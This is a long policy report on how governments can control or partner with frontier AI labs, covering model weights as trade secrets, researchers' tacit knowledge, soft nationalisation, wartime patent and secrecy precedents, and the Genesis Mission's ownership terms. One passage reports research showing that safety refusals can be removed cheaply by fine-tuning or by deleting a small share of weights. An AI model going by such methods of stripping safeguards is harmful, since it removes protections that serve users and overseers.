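# State control of, and partnership with, private AI labs: research staff and intellectual property

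## What governments can control in an AI lab

A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier labs employ the researchers and keep most of the technology secret. Governments want to use the models and, increasingly, to influence who else uses them. Their methods range from ordinary contracts to taking over a company, and what they get depends heavily on the method.

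In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disputed who decides how a privately built model may be used. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) would sign only contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of a model. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepted in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that military decisions belong to the Department and not to companies. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and by September one court had ruled for the Pentagon and another for the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The dispute concerned permission to use models that Anthropic had already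 supplied. A government might want much more than that, and how much it could get depends on which part of the lab it wants to control.

### Weights, code, data and machines

People who talk of seizing an AI model usually mean its weights, the numbers learned in training. A large model has billions of them, and a program uses them to turn an input into an output. Henderson and Lemley (2024) note in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that labs usually store weights in a standard format, and that anyone who has the file can usually write the software to run it. Weights can be copied like any other file, and the lab still has its own copy. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

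Lawyers have had trouble finding a property right that covers model weights. Henderson and Lemley think that US copyright probably does not. The US Copyright Office requires a human author with creative control over the work. Researchers choose the data and methods, but an automated process sets the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes whatever is purely functional. Courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, which nobody writes by hand either. Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from weights because object code translates something a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written original. That seems right, though they had no test case to go on. For Europe, *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), by the French law firm Dreyfus, reaches much the same conclusion. It says that a trained model is neither a protected database nor a copyright work,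 and that it is patentable only if it has some further technical effect.

The remaining form of protection is trade secrecy. Under the U.S. Code (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. Model weights "potentially" qualify, according to *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* by the law professor Camilla Hrdy (2025). She notes that releasing weights is a large part of what companies do when they call a model "open source", so they presumably regard their other weights as secrets. Courts are generous about what counts as a reasonable measure, and passwords and terms of use both help. But information that a user can extract with a few simple prompts arguably never had reasonable protection. By the same reasoning, a lab that gave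 its weights to a government agency without any promise of confidentiality might well weaken its claim that they are trade secrets.

Copyright claims and distillation can complicate matters for anyone who acquires a model, including a government. The US Copyright Office found in a May 2025 report that weights can contain copies of works the model memorised in training, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*. Writers and publishers may therefore have claims on a model, and a change of owner would not by itself settle them. Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's outputs, which copies some of its abilities without access to the weights. OpenAI alleges that the Chinese lab DeepSeek built its R1 model partly in this way. Whether distillation takes a trade secret is an open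 question among lawyers, according to Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context*. Labs forbid distillation in their terms of use, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce many of those terms.

Training code has firmer protection than weights, at least where people wrote it. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) explains that copyright covers the text of a program but not its methods or algorithms, and that the overall design of a model counts as an unprotected idea. A competitor who watches how a program behaves and then writes a separate version generally infringes nothing, according to *Developing and protecting AI systems*, by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). The method, which is the valuable part, is therefore again a trade secret. A state could copy the code as easily as the weights, but *Can You Nationalize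 a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former technical employee of a frontier lab who writes as jhallard, argues that the state might not be able to do much with it. Any rival lab would know at once how to use new chips, whereas an improvement that one lab devised for its own model architecture may not carry over to another's.

AI labs own little of their training data, having scraped much of it from the public internet. They can claim the work of selecting and cleaning it, and the records of how customers use their products. According to jhallard, these records are material for training the next model. A government could copy all the existing data at once, but it would get new records only as long as customers kept using the products.

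Computing capacity is legally the most ordinary part of a lab, because chips, buildings and gas turbines are physical property, which states have long experience of requisitioning. jhallard estimates that a government could turn an existing data centre over to another lab within weeks, if that lab could run it, but that redirecting orders for new chips would take months or years. Labs also rent much of their capacity from a few large cloud companies, so a state that cannot influence a lab directly may be able to do so through its cloud provider. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026) therefore expects that control over the release of models will involve labs, cloud providers and governments.

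### Why labs prefer secrets to patents

Patents have hardly come up so far because the younger labs file few of them. OpenAI filed 27 US patent applications in 2025 and Anthropic filed seven, according to figures from the data firm IFI Claims in Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026). DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI filed none for AI, while Google, which owns Google DeepMind, filed 671. The few patents OpenAI has sought are peripheral to its business. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* counted 35 OpenAI filings worldwide by late 2025, on such things as image generation and text editing, and none on the basic design of its models.

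Hrdy lists several practical reasons to choose trade secrets over patents. A lab can easily keep its methods secret when customers see only a model's outputs. A patent application can become public after eighteen months, whereas a trade secret lasts as long as its owner keeps it. Patent examiners may reject an algorithm as an abstract idea, and US patent law requires a human inventor. Trade secret law has no such requirement, which suits companies that delegate more and more of their research to their own models. Patents are also hard to enforce. If outsiders cannot work out how a lab trains its models, the lab will find it about as hard to tell whether outsiders are using its patented method.

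This preference affects what a government can do. A patent already describes the invention publicly, so a government that wants to use it only has to settle permission and payment. To use a trade secret, the government must first learn what the secret is, which requires access to the lab's files or staff.

### What only people know

Frontier research seems to rely on a good deal of tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that people carry. According to jhallard, there is no settled recipe for an advanced model. Staff choose the settings for very expensive training runs partly on hunch, and experiments occasionally succeed for reasons that nobody at the lab can explain.

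The law on employees does not help a government much here, because it works almost entirely by forbidding things. The statutory definition of a trade secret covers information however anyone stores it, so a lab can sue an engineer who carries a memorised method to a rival. It cannot stop the engineer from being good at the job. The US Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section, in *Theft of Commercial Trade Secrets*, puts an employee's general knowledge, skill and abilities outside the law's protection. California, moreover, does not enforce agreements not to work for a competitor, and researchers there change labs at will. These rules can keep knowledge where it is or let it go. No rule can make someone explain a thing well, or do it well for a new master. A government could order a lab to hand over every document it possessed and would still need the authors at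 hand to answer questions. If it prevented them from leaving, it would have their presence and not necessarily their effort. So a state can copy weights and seize machines, but it has to persuade researchers. (Whether pressure on a lab really drives them out is a separate question, and an empirical one.)

It is hard to say how much of a lab's lead consists of tacit knowledge, because the evidence is largely insiders' testimony. jhallard cites Meta, which hired leading researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI for tens of millions of dollars each and in early 2026 had still not caught up. This suggests that the knowledge belongs partly to teams and does not move with individual members, though companies fall behind for many reasons. This may change, because labs are trying to automate their own research. jhallard argues that a lab dependent on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks down under government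 pressure, while one in which fifteen executives oversee automated research looks much like a defence contractor, which governments know how to manage. With automated research, more of the know-how would presumably sit in weights, code and logs, which a state can copy.

### Ownership, access and decision rights

Governments deal with labs in at least six capacities, often in several at once.

| The state as | What it gets | What the lab keeps |
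|---|---|---|
| Customer | Use of a finished model on agreed terms | Weights, methods and whatever limits on use the contract preserves |
| Research partner | A share in joint results, and working contact with staff | The technology it brought to the project |
| Tester | Knowledge of what a model can do, sometimes before release | The decision to release, unless a law provides otherwise |
| Rule-maker | Power to demand reports, set conditions or forbid a release | Ownership and daily management |
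| Shareholder | Part of the profits, perhaps votes or a board seat | Management, if the stake is small |
| Owner | Title to the assets and the right to appoint managers | Nothing in law, though its staff may leave |

The arrangements in the table differ in ownership, access and decision rights, so they don't form a single scale of increasing control. Ownership is title to the company or its assets. Access is the ability to use, inspect or copy them. Decision rights are the power to decide what happens to them, such as whether to release a model and for which uses. A regulator can forbid a release without owning shares or having run the model. A government with non-voting shares owns part of a company but has no vote in its decisions. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) recommends that a separate public fund hold such non-voting shares, because a state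 that is at once shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority has a conflict of interest. The Pentagon already had access to Anthropic's models and wanted decision rights over them, without claiming ownership.

In practice the three tend to converge, mainly because of who holds the weights. A lab can train a model to refuse certain requests, and those refusals stay in the weights whatever the contract permits. jhallard imagines a government that wins its contract dispute, finds the model still refusing, and has to go back to the lab for a new version. But a government that held the weights could try fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular use. Henderson and Lemley cite research that found safeguards very easy to remove. Less than a dollar's worth of fine-tuning removed them from one version of ChatGPT, and in another experiment deleting three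 per cent of a model's weights was enough. Those were older models, and a model without its refusals is not necessarily reliable at the task in hand. Still, a customer with a copy of the weights may be able to remove the refusals without the lab's help, which a customer who reaches the model only through the lab's servers would need.

### Nationalisation, hard and soft

Nationalisation is the transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership. Soft nationalisation is growing government control over a company that stays privately owned. In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis forecast that the US government would take soft control of AI labs through a series of policy measures as its security worries grew, and would take full ownership only as a last resort. The measures ranged from reporting duties to government approval of a lab's chief executive. This breadth is a weakness of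 the concept, because these measures leave labs in very different positions. Kalash uses the word even more broadly, counting subsidies, export controls and dependence on government orders as nationalisation already under way. That definition would mean that most countries nationalised their arms makers long ago. It is more informative to ask whether a particular measure shifts ownership, access or decision rights.

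The Cairo Review divides the likely American path into stages. In the first, visibility, labs report on their models and computing clusters, and the government evaluates the models. In the second, conditional permission, the state has a say over risky deployments, who may use a model and any release of weights. The third, operational integration, involves classified development work, secure facilities, and government priority in the allocation of chips and power. Outright nationalisation becomes a serious option only if all this fails, or after a crisis.

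The scheme is useful as a description, but its order is doubtful. Amodei wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic's models were already running on classified networks and that the company had built custom models for national security customers. That is fairly advanced integration, yet by The Cairo Review's own account, showing the government a model before release was still voluntary in June.

The article is more convincing about why a takeover would come last. The government would first have to settle questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law, which would take time. The labs' business is also tied to cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products that belong to others. China's government faces fewer legal obstacles and therefore has less need to own the labs. It can direct private labs through licensing, procurement, computing capacity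 and party channels, which The Cairo Review calls "state steering". But those labs also depend on elite engineers who need room to experiment, so too much control could weaken the performance the government wants from them.

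## How earlier state programmes handled private researchers and inventions

The United States has several times brought private researchers and their inventions into state programmes, usually leaving the companies that employed them in private hands. People who call for a state-led AI effort tend to cite the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. That project took many of its methods from a broader research programme that worked through contracts. A generation earlier, the government had forced private aviation inventors to meet its demands by threatening to take their patents.

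### The aircraft patent pool of 1917

In 1909 Orville and Wilbur Wright sued their rival Glenn Curtiss, claiming that their patent on keeping an aeroplane level by twisting its wings also covered his wing flaps. Orville won in 1914, but Curtiss altered his controls slightly and the litigation had to start again. By early 1917, with the United States about to enter the First World War, the Wrights' successor company, Wright-Martin, was demanding $1,000 per aeroplane from other manufacturers. Some of them hesitated to take government contracts for fear of being sued, according to *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988).

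The government asked the aeroplane manufacturers to license their patents to one another, rather than buying the companies or hiring their engineers. Wright-Martin resisted until Congress passed legislation to take the patents by compulsory purchase. The manufacturers then formed an association whose members kept their own patents and let one another use them. A member paid $200 for each aeroplane it built, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss and $25 to the association. Payments to Wright-Martin and to Curtiss would stop at $2 million each, or earlier if the patent expired. When the public still complained about the price, the secretary of the navy threatened compulsory purchase again, and the association halved the royalties. Later inventions entered the pool free of charge unless arbitrators thought one important enough to deserve payment. Of the 159 patents that members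 took to arbitration between 1929 and 1935, 51 earned a cash award.

Historians disagree about whether the country needed the pool. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that patents were not keeping anyone from building aircraft and that officials invented the problem. Oxford University Press' *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (2014) summarises the argument, saying that the Wrights licensed their patent widely and never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing. It puts the resulting Wright royalty at one per cent, when Congress considered five per cent fair for an enemy-owned patent. The historian Tom Crouch, quoted in Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015), also saw little solid evidence that the lawsuits had held American aviation back.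 Bittlingmayer too attributes the modest royalties to the threat of government action. Whether or not there was a deadlock, the government was the main buyer and could take the patents, and it got a low price.

The pool's effect on later invention is harder to establish. Katznelson and Howells hypothesise that the pool depressed it, because patenting declined and aircraft sales hardly grew for a decade. The end of the war is an obvious alternative explanation, since by 1920 manufacturers were asking for protection against cheap surplus aircraft from Europe. Bittlingmayer thinks the pool did little harm, because companies could still compete by designing better aeroplanes. Douglas's share of the US passenger fleet rose from nothing in 1932 to 93 per cent in 1944, then fell to 27 per cent by 1965, which is good evidence of competition in those decades but little evidence about the 1920s. The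 pool lasted until 1975, when its members gave it up to settle a government lawsuit alleging that it had weakened competition in research.

### Two patent clauses for wartime research

In June 1940 President Roosevelt approved a committee to apply civilian science to weapons, and a year later he expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). The engineer Vannevar Bush led both. According to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat 2022), the office had about 1,500 people at its peak and contracted out its research. It spent over $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts. The radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) alone grew to nearly 4,000 people. Researchers worked for universities and companies, and the office reimbursed their employers' costs, including overheads. It also handled draft deferments for contractors'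 staff.

Companies bargained hard with the committee over who would own the inventions. Under the committee's first patent clause, later called the "short form", the government alone decided whether to patent an invention and who would hold the rights. Several companies refused to sign. Irvin Stewart, the OSRD's executive secretary, later said that the committee was asking them to "take their best men off their own problems" and work at cost. A company might bring years of its own know-how to a project, make a small adaptation for the government, and then be unable to use the result while a competitor could.

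After long negotiations the committee offered a second clause, the "long form". It gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention and gave the government an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to make and use it for military, naval and national defence purposes. The committee had wanted a licence for all government uses but failed to get it. If the contractor chose not to file, the government could take the patent and give the contractor a free licence. The short form remained in use where the government had supplied much of the equipment or staff, as in the big university laboratories, and in medicine, where researchers disapproved of patenting. Post-war agencies adopted parts of this patent policy, and current contract rules still separate a contractor's title from the government's licence.

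The office handled secret information differently. In its search for malaria drugs, it wanted compounds that companies regarded as proprietary, so it let companies submit them in confidence. Many took part without signing a formal contract, perhaps because the short form put them off. The office's final survey covered compounds from over 100 firms and institutions. Bush wanted more disclosure than the programme's head would allow, so the companies' cooperation meant less openness.

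A prototype also did not contain all the knowledge needed to make a radar set. The MIT researchers had expected to hand working models to manufacturers for mass production. Instead, manufacturers had to send engineers to the laboratory to learn about the device, and laboratory staff followed projects into the factory. The government of the 1940s thus transferred tacit knowledge by having people work together, and the same kind of knowledge makes an AI lab hard to copy.

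The dispute over ownership continued after the war. Senator Harley Kilgore proposed that the federal government own every patent from research it funded, but Bush successfully opposed him, as *It is time for a New Deal for mathematics* (2026) recounts. The essay adds that public grants later paid for foundational work on reinforcement learning, now a central method in AI, and that scientists lose their say over such ideas once companies take them up. Bush's settlement brought companies into research but gave the public no lasting share in what they developed from it.

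### Patents and secrecy in the Manhattan Project

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) ran the early research on nuclear fission and handed it to the Army in May 1943. Universities and companies continued to employ most of the researchers. Columbia, Berkeley and Chicago had led the early work. The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos under contract, and the chemical company du Pont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford.

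The terms on inventions were much stricter than for other wartime research. In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt ordered that the government control as much of the project as possible through patents. Officials then renegotiated the earlier long-form contracts into short-form ones and backdated the change, according to the official patent history by the Manhattan District (1946), the Army organisation in charge. What a company could keep depended on how much it had contributed:

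- A supplier of standard products kept any incidental inventions.
- A company that adapted its established products gave the government title, but kept at least the sole licence for uses outside the atomic field.
- A company that needed a lot of secret information from the project, and did research with it, could count only on a non-exclusive licence outside the field.
- An institution doing basic research had no guaranteed rights, though officials could grant some afterwards.

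Even in wartime, large companies obtained exceptions. General Electric at first insisted on keeping title to inventions that were not important to the Manhattan Project. Du Pont wanted no patent rights from its work at Hanford and no duty to report inventions.

The rules also applied to individuals. Before consultants learned anything about the project, they had to agree to disclose and assign their inventions. Their regular employers also had to consent in writing. Government employees and soldiers routinely assigned theirs. If a company lent an engineer to another contractor, the host's contract determined who owned what the engineer invented there. By the end of 1946, the patent staff had recorded about 5,600 inventions and approved some 2,100 for patent applications.

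Manhattan Project officials feared that scientists who held patents might use them to control what the government did with the work, according to WVIA (2008). The physicist Leo Szilard had already filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction and wanted compensation for it. An outsider might also patent something first. The project therefore filed its own applications. Patents normally publish the invention, but a law let the patent office keep these applications secret (the office can still order secrecy for private inventions, as Gross describes). In February 1946 the government confirmed at a hearing that it had filed applications on the bomb, Picker (2014) reports. *Patenting the bomb*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein, calls the scheme an ad hoc attempt at legal control. The scheme gave the government title to a new industry's inventions, but a secret patent application does little to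 stop anyone who works out the physics independently.

### Restricted data

Congress dealt with that gap in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission chose to release. The definition applied regardless of who had produced the data or paid for it. An idea that a physicist at a private company developed without government money or documents could therefore be restricted data as soon as the physicist thought of it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

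The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let physicists remain in private employment but made it a crime to disclose restricted data with reason to believe that it would harm the United States or help a foreign country. It also revoked patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material, and promised compensation for them. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own reactors under licence, patent civilian nuclear inventions and apply for access to restricted data, but it kept much the same definition of restricted data.

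The rule's constitutionality is still uncertain. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its writer had put together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the state may stop people from publishing what they have worked out themselves.

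### What happened when others could use the patents

Economists have studied two occasions on which the US government forced owners to share patents. During and after the First World War, American companies received licences to enemy-owned patents, many of them German, under the Trading with the Enemy Act. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, used data on nearly 130,000 chemical inventions to compare fields with and without such licensing, before and after it began. They found that licensing increased invention by Americans by 20 per cent, assuming that both groups of fields would otherwise have developed alike.

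An earlier version of *Compulsory Licensing* attributes most of the increase to learning by doing. The licences allowed new companies to produce the inventions, and the companies became better inventors by doing so. This implies that permission to use a rival's patent may not bring quick gains, because companies also need experience in producing the invention.

German patent owners do not seem to have given up inventing after the United States compelled licensing of their patents. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*, looked at German patents and found 28 per cent more invention in Germany in fields where the United States had compelled licensing. They think the true effect may be larger, because wartime demand had directed licensing towards fields with weaker prospects. Still, German companies lost exclusive rights in one foreign market, after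 a war, and had little reason to expect this to happen every year. A lab that expected its own government to take each new model might well behave differently.

The other case, Bell, was much more like a present-day technology giant. It controlled the American telephone system and ran Bell Labs, one of the leading industrial laboratories. In 1956 it settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license all its existing patents royalty-free, but it continued to own them and to employ its researchers. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, matched Bell's patents with similar patents from other owners and compared how much later innovation built on each group. In their 2017 working paper, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that innovation building on Bell's patents increased by 17 per cent, mostly because of young and small companies.

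The lasting gains occurred only outside telecommunications. The lawsuit had accused Bell of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment, and free patents did not give those competitors customers. An AI company that received a rival's methods might face the same problem if it could not also get computing capacity or reach users.

Government funding changes where researchers work and what they work on without compelling anyone to share. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) links OSRD contracts to patent records. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents. The study compares clusters, each made up of one technology in one county. Before 1940, patenting had followed parallel trends in clusters that later received more and less wartime funding. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50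 per cent more patents a year than those that had received none.

The wartime contractors' own later patents do not explain the difference. New companies started up in the funded places and others moved in. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that some of this activity may have come from elsewhere in the country, so they also compared technologies across countries. They found that after the war US patenting in the most heavily funded fields grew over 50 per cent more than patenting in Britain and France. This is fairly strong evidence that a short, large programme can build lasting research capacity, but it does not support taking control of existing laboratories.

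### Published patents and secret weights

The patent studies are about permission to use published inventions. A chemist in 1919 could read a German patent but had no right to use it. A frontier lab's trade secrets are unpublished, so a government would also have to compel the lab to disclose them, but the wartime programmes mostly obtained undisclosed knowledge by paying for it, promising confidentiality or bringing people together. Even with a copy of the current weights, learning to build the next model would presumably take practice, just as the chemical companies needed practice to make the German products.

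The restricted data rule is the closest precedent for controlling secret private research, but it too fits AI awkwardly. Congress wrote it when there was almost no private nuclear industry and almost all the relevant work had been done under government contracts. Congress could also define the restricted subject in terms of weapons and a few materials. But the methods that train a dangerous AI model also train ordinary commercial ones, so a similar rule for AI would put existing companies' main product under state secrecy.

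Wartime scientists also had fewer alternatives. Before the war, foundations and industry paid for most academic research, and federal money outside agriculture was scarce. The armed forces then conscripted more than ten million men, while the OSRD could offer funds, equipment and help with deferments. Many scientists evidently also thought the work was urgent. By October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, OSRD research had already involved 78 per cent of the country's top physicists, according to figures that Gross and Sampat (2022) take from Stewart. An AI researcher today can choose among several rich employers and may not agree with the government about the emergency. Several companies of 1940 refused the government's first terms, even though they had less to lose than a frontier lab would.

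## Government-led AI programmes and the labs that join them

The Genesis Mission is the US government's main programme for applying AI to scientific research. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The mission's terms are closer to those of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the wartime office that contracted out its research. Companies keep their researchers and existing models, while the government pays for joint projects and takes a licence to what they produce. Britain, South Korea, India and the European Union have made their own arrangements with AI developers, which also mostly leave the models with the developers.

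### The executive order

Trump put the energy secretary in charge, and the Department of Energy already had much of what the programme needed. Its national laboratories, some of which date from the Manhattan Project, run several of the world's fastest supercomputers and hold decades of experimental data. The secretary had to combine these into an "American Science and Security Platform", which would also offer AI models for particular sciences, robotic laboratories, and AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps unaided). He had 90 days to list the available computing resources, including any that industry could offer, and 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. The programme depended on Congress for money, because an executive order cannot appropriate any.

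The order directs the secretary to use standard agreements to work with outside partners that have advanced AI, data, computing or scientific expertise, but it does not mention frontier labs by name. One such agreement is the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner negotiate their rights to the results. The secretary must also vet everyone who wants to use the platform and "establish clear policies for ownership, licensing, trade-secret protections, and commercialization" of the mission's intellectual property.

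That passage covers the questions a company's lawyers would ask: who holds title to a result, who else may use it, what the national laboratories must keep confidential, and who may sell it. It leaves the answers to the department, which has no deadline for this task, unlike the work on the platform. The passage applies only to intellectual property "developed under the Mission", so it gives the government no claim to a model that a lab built beforehand and brings to the Mission.

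The policies must also cover "innovations arising from AI-directed experiments", in which an AI system decides what to test next and robots may do the testing. If a system found a useful alloy this way and no person contributed to the idea, the alloy could not be patented in the US, because a US patent requires a human inventor. Whoever held the data would have to rely on secrecy. If a national laboratory supplied the robots and a company supplied the model, both could hold the data.

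### Memoranda and the consortium

Companies join the Genesis Mission by signing a memorandum, becoming a member of its consortium or taking part in a funded project, and many do more than one. The memoranda came first. On 18 December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, AMD, Amazon Web Services and the cloud company CoreWeave. According to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025), these were memoranda of understanding, and signatories needed only to have expressed interest or to have a relevant project with the department already. Such a memorandum normally records what the parties hope to do without obliging them to do it.

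The memorandum changed little for some companies. FedScoop reported that Amazon was already developing AI tools with the Idaho National Laboratory and that OpenAI was already working across the national laboratories. Radical AI, a New York start-up with no active projects at the department, negotiated the wording until the memorandum reflected the company's speciality.

The department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 as a single point of contact for companies, universities and others. Its administrator is TechWerx, an intermediary that the non-profit institute RTI International runs for the department. Members meet in working groups on AI models, data, computing and robotics. According to RTI International, the groups prepare collaboration "under future project agreements", so joining a working group does not by itself settle who will own the results. The consortium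 had about 40 members in July and about 70 in November.

In July the department put members' commitments at more than $800 million. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion by 8 October. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD committed $1 billion and $500 million, and OpenAI committed $200 million. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, account for the remaining $700 million.

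These commitments are in AI tools and computing credits, not cash. A company can value its credits at the price it charges customers, which is presumably more than the service costs to provide. The access is also temporary, since researchers can use the credits to query a model or run a machine, but the department keeps neither when the credits run out.

### The funded projects

Project awards are more substantial because they involve funding and a binding agreement. On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy selected the first 278 projects from more than 5,000 proposals. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Companies are much more common as junior partners. They make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions, partly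 because the department required large teams to include a company.

A second round in October added 12 larger awards, together worth $159 million, and six smaller ones. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects. The projects are scientific and fairly specific. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, is building a computer simulation of its experimental fusion device, and the University of California San Diego is enlarging a database of RNA structures to train models on. The largest award of the July round, $60 million over three years, is for making nuclear plants faster and safer to build. None of them would build a general-purpose model that competes with the frontier labs' models. The labs mainly supply models, which the project teams can use through the platform.

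### Who owns what a project produces

The Department of Energy has published a template of the terms it offers to project teams, *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), dated 2 July. An other transaction agreement is a government agreement outside the ordinary procurement rules, so its intellectual property terms are negotiable. Each award combines a main agreement with one of two patent clauses and one of two data clauses. The team members then sign a further agreement among themselves. Signed awards may differ from the template, but the template is the most detailed evidence of how the department is carrying out the order's instruction on ownership.

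A company may keep title to anything it invents during the project. The government gets a permanent, free licence to use the invention anywhere in the world, or to have others use it on its behalf. The licence expressly covers developing and distributing AI models for science, and is broader than the defence licence the OSRD had to settle for.

The company's title to its inventions is conditional. It must generally report an invention within two months after the inventor discloses it to the company, and it can lose the rights if it fails to report or decides not to seek a patent. It must also promise that products based on the invention will be made substantially in the United States. If it breaks that promise, the department can take every invention made under the award without compensation. These conditions adapt the usual federal rules for inventions made with public money.

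The patent clauses do not fit AI-directed experiments very well. They cover patentable inventions, and the duty to report an invention begins when an inventor describes it in writing, so a discovery with no human inventor would seem to fall outside them. The data terms would still cover it, because they define an "AI artifact" to include a model's outputs along with its code, prompts, training data and weights. Each party owns the artifacts it develops alone, and the parties jointly own those they develop together. If a company's system, working on its own in a company laboratory, found a new alloy, the company would own the record of it. In a shared laboratory, the parties would have to decide who had "developed" the system's output.

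#### Weights count as data

Because the template treats weights as data, the choice between the two data clauses matters a great deal to an AI company. Under the open clause, the government gets unlimited rights in everything the company delivers, including the right to publish it. Under the proprietary clause, the company can mark models and datasets that it develops in the project as protected. The government may use them but must keep them confidential for five years, the period set in the accompanying data use agreement. After that, it has unlimited rights in them as well. Few companies today would see much value in keeping a model from 2021 secret.

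Trade secrets that the company developed with its own money get longer protection, with no set end date. The government may use them internally and share them with its support contractors and the national laboratories if they keep them confidential. The government's rights in data also depend on what the company delivers. A frontier lab that keeps its model on its own servers and lets scientists query it presumably delivers the answers but not the weights.

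#### Fine-tuning a company's model

The harder case is a model that a lab brings to a project and a national laboratory then fine-tunes on, say, the results of fusion experiments. The data use agreement offers three ways to allocate the fine-tuned weights:

- The party that did the fine-tuning owns them, subject to the licence conditions of the original model.
- The parties own them jointly, subject to the same need for a licence.
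- The national laboratory owns the architecture and training code, the company owns the weights for the particular task, and each licenses its part to the other for the project and for government purposes.

The last option would suit a model that the team designs from scratch. It would be strange for a frontier lab, whose model has an architecture long before the project starts.

Whichever they choose, a separate clause on what each party brings to the project gives the company a strong position. The company licenses its existing models to the project free of charge, but only for the project's work, and it can revoke the licence. Using the models after the project ends requires a new agreement. Because a fine-tuned model consists mostly of the model it started from, a national laboratory could own the fine-tuned weights and still need the company's permission to run them. If the company refused,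 the laboratory would keep its data and experience but would have to start again with another model.

The parties must also agree who may deploy the finished model. The template offers two versions of this term and does not favour either. In the first, the company may deploy the model within the United States. The department and the national laboratory keep permanent licences, but promise not to pass unpublished material outside the government for two years, except for confidential use by contractors. In the second, the department and the laboratory's operator get the right to deploy. The company may keep using and modifying the model, but may distribute it only to its own support contractors. A company that hoped to sell the model would insist on the first version.

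Teams can avoid most of this by releasing their work openly. One version of the agreement with a national laboratory requires the parties to release everything they generate, including weights, under an open-source licence, and forbids them to exchange any proprietary information. This version is simple, but it excludes any lab that wants to contribute a closed model's weights or methods. In August 2026 the department invited applications to a separate Genesis Open Models Initiative.

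#### Foreign customers and project staff

The proprietary terms restrict a company's choice of customers more than its ownership. For two years after the award ends, the company needs the department's written approval before it gives a foreign-controlled entity access to unpublished results or a licence to the inventions. The restriction has no time limit for entities controlled by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus or any other country the department adds to the list. Both rules exempt a free licence to the general public. A company may therefore publish a model for anyone to download, if export controls allow it, but needs permission to sell the same model privately to a British customer.

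The July template's restrictions on foreign companies also fit poorly with the mission's foreign partnerships. In June the department and Japan agreed on a $1 billion information-sharing partnership, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Under the template, a Japanese company can take part in an award only if the department grants a waiver, and it would need approval to receive unpublished results.

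The government has a say over which researchers work on a project, but not over whom the company employs. The company sends the department an annual list of the project's staff. The researchers named in the application must disclose their other funding and their foreign connections, and new ones need approval before they start. Anyone in a foreign talent recruitment programme that US law classes as malign is barred from the project. If the department's review finds a security risk, the department can require the company to take a person off the project, and the company cannot appeal against the review. That person remains the company's employee and can return to its commercial work immediately.

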